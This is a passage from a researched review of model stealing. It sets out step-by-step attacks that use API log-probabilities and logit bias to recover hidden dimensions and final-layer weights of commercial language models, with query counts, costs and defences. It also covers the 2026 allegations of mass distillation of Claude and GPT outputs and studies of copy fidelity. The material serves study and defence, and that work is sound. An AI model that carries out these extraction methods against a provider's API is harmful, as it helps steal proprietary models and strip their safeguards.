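No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number between −100 and 100, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Customers use this to block unwanted words, for example. Together, the two features were enough to reconstruct a full logit vector:

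1. Send a prompt and note the most likely next token, say "the".
2. Send the prompt again with a bias of 20 on an unlikely token, say "zebra". Both tokens are now in the top five, with log-probabilities of −0.03 for "zebra" and −4.53 for "the".
3. Subtract one from the other. A log-probability is a logit minus a term that is the same for every token in the answer, so that term cancels. With the bias, "zebra" is 4.5 ahead of "the", so without it "zebra" is 15.5 behind.
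4. Repeat for the rest of the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, always comparing them with "the".

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the hidden dimension can stop after slightly more than $h$ tokens, because the logits for those tokens have the same number of independent directions as the full vectors. The researchers saved more queries by using the bias to make the model repeat one token many times. Each repetition lengthens the text before the next token, so a single query returns log-probabilities for many different prompts.

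They also worked out attacks on APIs that reveal less. If a service shows only the top token's log-probability, the attacker can lower another token's logit by 1, which makes all the others slightly more likely. If the lowered token had a probability of 10%, the top token's log-probability rises by 0.065, and the attacker can calculate the 10% from that rise. If the service shows no log-probabilities at all, the attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's.

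| What the service shows | Method | Queries per logit | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Compare four tokens with a reference | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
| Top log-probability | Lower one token's logit by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| Chosen token only | Search for one token's bias at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 bits |
| Chosen token only | Search for many biases at once | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |

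They estimate that the last method is within a factor of two of the best possible, because each answer names only one token and so contains limited information.

### Results on open and commercial models

The researchers first tested the attack on open models, where they could compare the results with the real weights:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
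| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

GPT-2 Small's internal state has 768 dimensions, but it hardly varies from prompt to prompt along about a dozen directions. At ordinary precision, rounding errors hide these directions. When the researchers ran the model with 64-bit numbers, all 768 appeared. The attack therefore measures the number of directions along which the state varies noticeably, which can be smaller than its full number of dimensions.

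After alignment with the best-fitting $h\times h$ matrix for each model, the recovered $W$ typically differed from the real one by between 0.00003 and 0.0006 per weight, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix. This attack, unlike those on ReLU networks, needs little numerical precision. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or even 4 bits did not change the measured dimension.

They then attacked five OpenAI models:

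| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. The researchers extracted the full matrix only for ada and babbage, with a typical error below 0.0007 per weight after alignment. They didn't try to extract it for the other three, to keep those weights secure. This is unusually strong evidence about a commercial system because the models' owner checked the result against the real weights. When Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon, they could only check whether the copies gave the same answers.

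Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. They chose these models because OpenAI had given permission in advance, and they deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they didn't publish the dimensions of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 were also vulnerable to the attack, so the researchers warned the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI then changed its API so that a logit bias no longer affected the returned log-probabilities, which blocked the comparison between "zebra" and "the". Google also introduced defences.

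### An independent estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 full sets of next-token probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The API made this harder by returning slightly different numbers for the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They sorted the answers by the gap between the top two tokens' log-probabilities, which differed between copies and didn't change when they biased other tokens.

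The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs can only make the measured number too high. About 500 corrupted outputs among the 6,000 would explain the difference. But OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which isn't a power of two, and a dimension three times as large, 4,608, would fit the measurement without any corrupted outputs. The estimate of 4,096 is therefore uncertain, and so is the guess that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, which is based on other models with a hidden dimension of 4,096.

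Finlayson and colleagues also used the trick from the toy example, in which two logits were enough to work out the other two. Once an attacker has collected $h$ independent outputs, about $h$ logits determine all the rest for any new prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and five log-probabilities per answer, the attacker then needs about 800 queries for a full output instead of 20,000. This makes it cheaper to collect full probabilities for training a copy, though the attacker still has to train it.

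The method can also identify which model produced an output, because two models almost never share the same space of possible logits. In a test on Pythia-70M, it distinguished one version saved during training from the versions saved just before and after it. A customer could use this to discover that a provider had quietly changed a model, and a developer could catch a company reselling its open model in breach of the licence. The method wouldn't detect a copy trained on another model's text, because such a copy has its own projection layer.

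### What the last layer leaves out

An attacker who has $W$ knows which logit vectors the model can produce, but not which one it produces for a given prompt. In the toy model, the attacker knows that (4, 3, 7, 1) is possible and (4, 3, 7, 2) isn't, but has to query the model to find out which prompt produces the first vector. The rest of the model, which turns text into the internal state $g(p)$, is still on the server. The recovered layer is also a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, the projection matrix has about 131 million weights ($32{,}000\times4{,}096$), around 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer.

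They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack by even one more layer. The method depends on the last step being linear and producing many more numbers than it receives, which leaves most of the space of possible outputs empty. Removing that step leaves the internal state, which has only $h$ numbers. These usually vary in all $h$ directions, so counting directions again reveals nothing new. The layer that produced them is nonlinear, so its outputs aren't simply combinations of a few earlier ones. The attacker also doesn't know that layer's inputs, because they come from all the layers below. The attacker can choose the text, but the layer-by-layer attacks on ReLU networks require inputs that can be changed by tiny amounts, and text can't be changed that way.

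Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that no method could recover all of the next layer from queries, because many different versions of it give identical outputs. In one toy model, a layer of 32 units takes as input an internal state of 64 numbers, through $32\times64=2{,}048$ weights. But the states that reach the layer vary in only eight directions. Changes to the weights that act only in the other 56 directions have no effect on the output, so queries cannot determine $32\times56=1{,}792$ of the unknowns. Adding two units that cancel each other out also leaves the output unchanged, so the width of the layer is uncertain too.

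Khilar's result is an example rather than a theorem about real models, and it concerns weights more than behaviour. Like the hidden symmetries of ReLU networks, weights that never affect an output don't prevent an attacker from copying the behaviour. The example leaves open whether an attacker could recover the parts of the layer that do affect the output, and it shows that some information about them leaks. The toy layer's output states spanned 40 directions but lay on a curved surface with only about eight dimensions, which the attacker could measure from the recovered states.

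### Low rank across whole sequences

An attacker could skip recovering $g(p)$ and look for a simpler calculation that produces the same outputs. Several theorems show how to do this for models with a particular regularity, and experiments suggest that real language models have this regularity to some extent.

The rank of a table of numbers is the number of independent rows it has, and every other row is a combination of those. If each row holds the next-token logits for one prompt, the architecture guarantees a rank of at most $h$. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, extended the table to include many possible continuations of the prompts. Each row is still a prompt, but each column is now a continuation paired with a token, and each entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and continuation. The architecture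 does not guarantee that this larger table has low rank.

If its rank is only $d$, they proved, a list of $d$ numbers summarises everything about the prompt that affects later text. Each new token $y_t$ multiplies the list by a matrix:

$$x_t=A_{y_t}\,x_{t-1},\qquad \text{next-token logits}=B\,x_t.$$

The matrices can also depend on the position in the text. An attacker who learned the matrices would have a working copy that uses no attention layers or other nonlinear steps before the final softmax.

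Golowich and colleagues measured such tables for open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba, using up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. The singular values fell gradually, without the sudden drop that reveals the hidden dimension. In OLMo-7B, the thousandth singular value was still about a fortieth of the first, so the tables were only approximately low-rank. This pattern hardly changed as the tables grew. It was weaker in an untrained model, so it comes from training.

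The researchers then used the pattern to generate text. They represented a target prompt as a weighted combination of other prompts, some of them nonsense made by shuffling words. To choose each new token, they got OLMo-1B's logits after each of those other prompts and combined them with the same weights. The resulting probabilities were closer to the model's real ones than those of an earlier training checkpoint. But this procedure doesn't produce a copy, because it queries the original at every step. To find the weights, the researchers also had to query the model with the target prompt itself, followed by various continuations. They suggest that a different model could supply the weights, but they didn't test this.

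### Learning a model from queries alone

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, assume the least access. Their attacker sends the beginning of a text and gets back a random continuation, with no logits or probabilities. They proved that an attacker can learn any model whose table of continuation probabilities, rather than logits, has low rank. The number of queries is polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the accuracy required. In outline, the attack works as follows:

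1. Find a small set of prompts whose continuation probabilities can be combined to give those of any other prompt. If the rank is 50, then 50 prompts are enough.
2. Work out how adding each possible token to those prompts changes the combination.
3. To generate text, keep track of the weights in the combination and update them after every token.

Small errors in the weights could multiply at each update until the text was useless. Liu and Moitra's main advance was to correct the estimate after each token by moving it to the closest one that meets certain constraints. The finished copy and the original then assign nearly the same probability to any set of possible texts. This is much stronger agreement than similar wording or matching multiple-choice answers. But the theorem covers only models with low rank in this sense, such as hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model with a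 fixed number of internal states. Golowich and colleagues consider hidden Markov models too simple to generate meaningful language.

Low rank in the logits is more realistic, but it makes the attacker's task harder. Even a model of rank two can encode noisy parity, a problem researchers believe nobody can learn efficiently from random samples. Golowich and colleagues therefore let the attacker see the logits of every possible next token after any text, and proved that an attacker with this access can efficiently learn any model whose logit table has exactly low rank. Real models don't meet this condition, so *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the theorem to models that come close to it.

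The main difficulty is that the theorem by Golowich and colleagues requires the error of the best rank-$d$ approximation to shrink as $1/d^{C}$ for some large constant $C$. If $C$ were just 1, doubling the rank would halve the error. For OLMo2-1B, they measured a rate of about $1/d^{0.1}$, at which halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as large. They acknowledge the difference in exponents but consider the assumption a reasonable approximation to real models. The difference is so large that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can copy OLMo2-1B, let alone a commercial model.

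They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The copy had a rank of 4,000 and produced sentences such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". The approach can therefore generate readable text, but that isn't evidence that the copy closely matches the original. The general form of the copy is also very large. At rank 4,000, the matrix for a single token has 16 million entries, twice the number of parameters in the original model.

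### What commercial APIs reveal now

The largest providers no longer offered full next-token logits by the time Golowich and colleagues described them as something many APIs support. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (October 2025) reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (June 2025) described OpenAI's API as offering a logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. An attacker could still find any other token's log-probability by searching for the bias that made the model choose it.

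Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues wrote in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (July 2026) that major models no longer allowed the queries used in the 2024 attack, but that the slower search might still work. At the rates Carlini and colleagues measured, the search needs 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Finding a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires about 17 million logits, so the attack would take about 62 million queries instead of 4 million. Removing the logit bias altogether would stop the attack, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but customers would lose a useful feature.

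A provider that wants to keep returning logits could add noise to them. Adding fresh noise to every answer is a weak defence, because an attacker can repeat each query and average the results. Boyle and colleagues found that about 40 repetitions were enough in their tests. Using the same noise for every prompt doesn't work either, since it changes the measured dimension by at most one. They also tried drawing random numbers and sorting them into the same order as the logits, so that the most likely tokens would stay the same. On Mistral-7B, an open model, the sorted noise revealed the hidden dimension by itself, because the order of the tokens contains so much information about the logits.

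Their preferred defence calculates the noise from the internal state and a secret key. Repeating a prompt then gives the same answer, while different prompts get unrelated noise. Before adding the noise, the service reshapes the logits so that the order of the top tokens is less likely to change. This stopped all the attacks they tried, with little loss of quality. Carlini and colleagues had instead suggested misleading the attacker by appending random numbers to the internal state and extra columns to $W$. In their test, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768.

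## Reports of mass copying from commercial language models

A company that sells access to a language model can see how many queries it receives, what they ask for and something about who sends them. In 2026, several American companies used such records to accuse others, mostly Chinese competitors, of copying their models on a large scale. Their reports are the best evidence of how much text people collect from leading commercial models. But the accusing companies don't see how the answers are used, so their reports contain much less information about the copies.

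### Anthropic's counts

The most detailed figures come from *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (each a query and its answer). It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three mainly targeted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and carrying out tasks with many steps.

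DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. In other queries, it asked Claude for politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to produce behaviour that Claude doesn't normally show, rather than trying to copy Claude faithfully.

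Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but the timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans.

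In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories and gave totals for five:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
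| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages are the totals divided by the number of days, and the first two assume that the period covers all three months. Ranking the companies by daily average changes their order, because DeepSeek's rate was more than three times Moonshot's. These totals can't simply be added to earlier ones, because the periods may overlap. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the American think tank SCSP, cites Anthropic's June figure of 28.8 million exchanges with Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, a period that overlaps with the one in the table. The report also warns that all such counts are allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

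A count of exchanges can overstate how many training examples a laboratory took from a model. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but most were requests to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected. Xiaomi used some of its queries to judge the quality of answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed them the replies as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some for training. The counts can also be too low. SenseTime, one of the two laboratories without a total, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a count of its own queries would miss.

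Even so, the volume is easily large enough to matter. Alibaba's total is more than 120 times the 1.2 million examples that Guha and colleagues used to greatly improve a small model. Anthropic believes the material helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, 3.5 to 3.7.

### OpenAI and the American government

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a much smaller operation that began in the first week of July and targeted the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

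Even so few prompts could be valuable, because Zhang and colleagues substantially improved a student model with only 10,000 answers that included the full reasoning. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson that it was withholding more information for security reasons.

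These accusations followed others. In February, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In April, a White House memo alleged that China was running a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

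The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation in September, in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also make allegations about particular models, for example that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

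Some of these links are hard to interpret. The advisory lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, can't have contributed to the original R1, which came out in early 2025, because they appeared in the second half of that year. DeepSeek later released updated versions of R1 and V3, which may explain part of the list, but the advisory doesn't separate the versions. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have queried it without using OpenAI's service.

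The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. But the amount of text a company collects only shows how much effort it made, and the benefit could be large or small. For example, in the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, ten times as many queries often made a copy worse.

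Anthropic and OpenAI have now separately accused Moonshot, each based on traffic to its own service, which makes it less likely that either company misidentified a customer. The advisory may add less evidence than it seems to, since the agencies could have relied partly on the companies' data. The companies also have an interest in the outcome. They compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

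### The replies from China

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. It said that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Chinese officials had similarly called distillation a standard way to develop AI in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments.

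The accused companies have said less in response than the government has. Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters' questions about its research. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but reported no reply. SCSP reports that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

Both sides, including Anthropic and the three American agencies, accept that distillation itself is legitimate, but they disagree about permission and deception. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, though breaking those terms isn't in itself a crime. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several American companies that base products on open Chinese models. The cases aren't equivalent, because the Chinese developers published their weights for others to use.

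Some of the best evidence that Chinese developers use American models comes from the developers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and other records. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. This evidence doesn't require an accuser to identify anonymous accounts, but it covers only openly published projects and can't be used to estimate the size of any hidden ones.

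### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne does not name any of the three, and none of them gave an estimate that others could check.

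SCSP compared the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. These figures are approximate because SCSP read the values off a chart. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

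The timing is hard to explain by distillation alone. Chinese models had almost closed the gap by January 2025, only a few months after the earliest campaigns dated in the advisory. The gap then grew again during a year when, according to the agencies, several campaigns were running. All of Anthropic's dated counts come from 2026. However, earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and Chinese models might have fallen further behind in 2025 without copying. SCSP itself concludes that the benchmarks can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of China's own engineering.

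A good estimate of how much distillation contributed would require training the same model twice, once with the text from American models and once without it, and only the accused laboratories could do that for their own models. Comparing the model with its alleged teacher isn't enough, because the student may have had most of its skill before it was trained on the teacher's text, as in Zhang and colleagues' test on competition mathematics. The American official's claim is therefore unproven. The weaker claim, that distillation was one of several important factors, fits the volumes that Anthropic reported and the controlled experiments, but nobody has established how large a factor it was.

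### No measure of fidelity

None of these disclosures measures how often an accused model gives the same answers as its alleged source. The companies and agencies use words such as "extract" and "replicate", but their evidence concerns skills that a laboratory wanted its model to have. A model could learn to fix software as well as Claude while making different mistakes and writing in a different style.

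Using several teachers also limits how closely a student can match all of them. According to the advisory, Moonshot used more than a dozen models from four American companies. If two teachers choose different options on 20 of 100 multiple-choice questions, a student that agrees with the first on all 100 can agree with the second on only 80.

Researchers could measure fidelity by giving an accused model and its alleged source the same questions. They would also need comparison models that weren't trained on the source's outputs, because in the test by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, a model that wasn't a copy agreed with the original more often than any of the copies did. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude, researchers would also need to run the downloadable version of Kimi on their own machines. Otherwise they might compare Claude with itself and find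 almost perfect agreement.

### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic has worded its claim about lost safeguards in different ways. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. In September it wrote that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) stated more cautiously that companies have in practice released such models without "proportionally robust safeguards".

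Some safeguards can't carry over because they aren't part of the text that a student learns from. Anthropic, for example, runs separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, and it can ban an account. But Claude also declines some requests in its replies, and a student can learn to do the same, as Gudibande and colleagues' copies of ChatGPT did, if its training data includes enough examples. A laboratory that collects mostly solutions to programming problems would give its student few refusals to learn from, and could delete those. The September wording is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may describe what happened in these campaigns.

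Anthropic adds that, in its own research, training on a leading model's answers could give a student dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about either subject. Anthropic published no figures for this finding, but if it is right, a student could gain those skills from data with hardly any examples of when to refuse. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu tried to collect answers to hacking problems from Claude Fable, gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and turned to models it considered less protected.

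Testing whether training on Claude's text changes a model's safety would require comparing how often the same model refuses harmful requests before and after that training. Neither Anthropic's February report nor its September report includes such a test. Showing that an accused model obeys harmful requests wouldn't settle the question, because its developer may have done little safety training of its own.

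### Less data taken

In October, Anthropic estimated that new defences had reduced the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted by around 90 to 99% (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). It called this early evidence. The estimate can cover only the copying that Anthropic detects. The defences also cost Anthropic money, because the copiers were paying customers. Anthropic had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement.

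The figure measures the amount of data taken, not the quality of the copies. Even if Alibaba's exchanges had fallen by 99%, 1.5 million would have remained over three months, more than the number of examples Guha and colleagues used. 许 also reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained its own copies. A copy trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and one trained only on summaries of that reasoning solved 71.8%. These scores measure task accuracy, and without the starting model's score they don't show how much either copy learned from Claude. They suggest, though, that a copier who loses access to the full reasoning can still train a capable programming model.

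## Where copies have been found to differ from their originals

Researchers have compared copies with their originals input by input in the laboratory, where they have both models, and some of the differences they found are predictable. None of the reports on mass copying includes such a comparison.

### Training the same copy twice

If two copies trained on the same transfer set give different labels for the same picture, at least one of them must disagree with the victim, and only chance decided which label each copy gives. Jagielski and colleagues used this idea to test how far a victim's answers determine a copy. They trained copies on a victim's answers to the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST and varied only the randomness of training, which affects the initial weights and the order of the pictures.

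They measured agreement on ordinary test images, on adversarial images made by shifting each pixel's brightness by a tenth of its range, and on uniformly random inputs:

| What stayed fixed | Test images | Adversarial images | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Initial weights | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Picture order | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

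Fixing both random seeds, the numbers that start the random number generators, raised agreement by 0.3 points on test images, 6.5 on the adversarial inputs and 5.5 on the random inputs. An attacker doesn't normally know the victim's seeds. Even with both seeds fixed, training didn't repeat exactly, because the graphics processor adds up many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Rounding can make the total depend on that order. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if you start from the left and 101 if you start from the right. Each training step builds on the weights from the step before, so tiny differences can grow until the two networks have clearly different weights.

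Nearly all of the 90 models in this experiment agreed on how to label the half of the test images that were most typical of their class. The training set has many pictures like a plain pair of trousers, and any network that fits those pictures will label a new pair correctly. A long shirt that could pass for a dress resembles fewer training pictures, so a small shift in the decision boundary can change its label.

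Copies can exceed the limit of about 93.4% fidelity that Jagielski and colleagues give even for an attacker with the victim's exact training set. Their figure comes from Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was only about 90%, so the test set has many doubtful pictures. On SVHN's house numbers, where the victim was 97.36% accurate, a copy made with 4,000 queries reached 97.61% fidelity. In a preliminary test on Fashion-MNIST, fidelity rose from 95% to 96.5% when the attacker could also see the victim's gradients. When Jagielski and colleagues calculated the weights of small MNIST networks instead of training copies, the resulting networks matched the victims on all 10,000 test images.

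### Students that could match their teachers but don't

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) showed that a student model often fails to match its teacher, even under better conditions than an attacker usually has. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities and often had its exact architecture, in which case a student with the same weights as the teacher would have matched it perfectly. On CIFAR-100, with a 20-layer network that was right on 70.5% of test images, student and teacher agreed on only 77.2%.

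A student may differ from its teacher because it hasn't seen enough of the teacher's answers. Adding 50,000 generated images raised agreement on test images, though it stayed below 80% for a 56-layer network, and agreement on the training images fell to 95%. Adding random noise or unrelated images made the students worse on every measure. With teachers that averaged the predictions of five networks, the best training method reached 86% agreement.

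Students trained on the teacher's own training images were more accurate but less faithful to the teacher than students trained on new images of the same kind. An attacker who wants fidelity may therefore be slightly better off in this respect without the victim's training data.

The larger problem was that training didn't find the matching weights. The 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then gave the student a head start by mixing the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ with random ones $\theta_r$:

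$$\theta_s=\lambda\,\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_r.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student still matched the teacher poorly, but at 0.375 agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The training loss has many valleys, and the student settles in the one where it starts, even if the teacher is in another. Starting from the teacher's initial, untrained weights did not improve agreement, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

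These tests required removing batch normalisation, a standard component that keeps running averages from training. Two networks that use it could have identical weights and still give different answers.

A small network was much easier to copy. Stanton and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 on 200 handwritten digits, so it got about 15% of test digits wrong. They then trained a network of the same design on the first network's outputs for hundreds of thousands of characters. The two agreed on over 99% of test digits, so the copy must have repeated more than nine in ten of the original's mistakes. Training on outputs can therefore produce a faithful copy, errors included, when the network is small and queries are plentiful.

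Stanton and colleagues also compared each teacher with students trained to copy a different teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did, so much of the agreement came from both models being good at the task.

Later work confirms the main result. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement on test data was below 100% on every dataset it tried, even between identical architectures. It also found that when data is scarce, the students that benefit most from distillation match their teachers best. The link between matching the teacher and performing well is weaker in language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation made students' text more like the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that this similarity did little to predict how well a student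 performed. The 2023 copies that had ChatGPT's style without its knowledge are an extreme case.

### Many copies that fit about equally well

If many different models fit the victim's outputs, a fidelity score describes only one of them. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) tried to measure how much the others could differ. They trained one victim per dataset and extracted copies with two attacks, the adaptive version of Knockoff Nets and a standard attack that trains on the returned probabilities. They made variants of each copy by dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of a network. For most datasets, they made 5,000 variants at each of ten dropout rates, from 1% to 10%.

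They compared the variants $h$ with a reference model $h_0$ on $n$ test inputs, using two measures:

$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h}\,\mathbb{1}\left[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\right],\qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{h}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\right].$$

Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any one variant disagrees with it.

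The main tests used American census data and networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The ambiguity and discrepancy figures are for dropout rates of up to 3%, at which the variants stay closest to the victim:

| Prediction | Fidelity of Knockoff copies | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Above 0.91 | 0.20 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Has a job | About 0.95 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
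| Same home as a year ago | Close to 1 | 0.40 to 1.00 | Close to 0 |

The discrepancy and ambiguity in the last row are compatible because different variants can change the predictions for different people. Suppose there are ten people and ten variants, and each variant changes the prediction for a different person. Each variant disagrees with the reference model on one person in ten, so discrepancy is 10%. But everyone's prediction changes in some variant, so ambiguity is 100%. With 5,000 variants, each would have to change only one prediction in 5,000 for ambiguity to reach 100%.

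This also means that ambiguity depends on how many variants the researchers make. If each variant changes a random 0.1% of predictions, 39% of people will have had a different prediction at least once after 500 variants, and 99% after 5,000. An ambiguity of 1.00 is therefore less alarming than it sounds. It is still surprising, because we would expect the same borderline people to change repeatedly, rather than everyone to change at least once.

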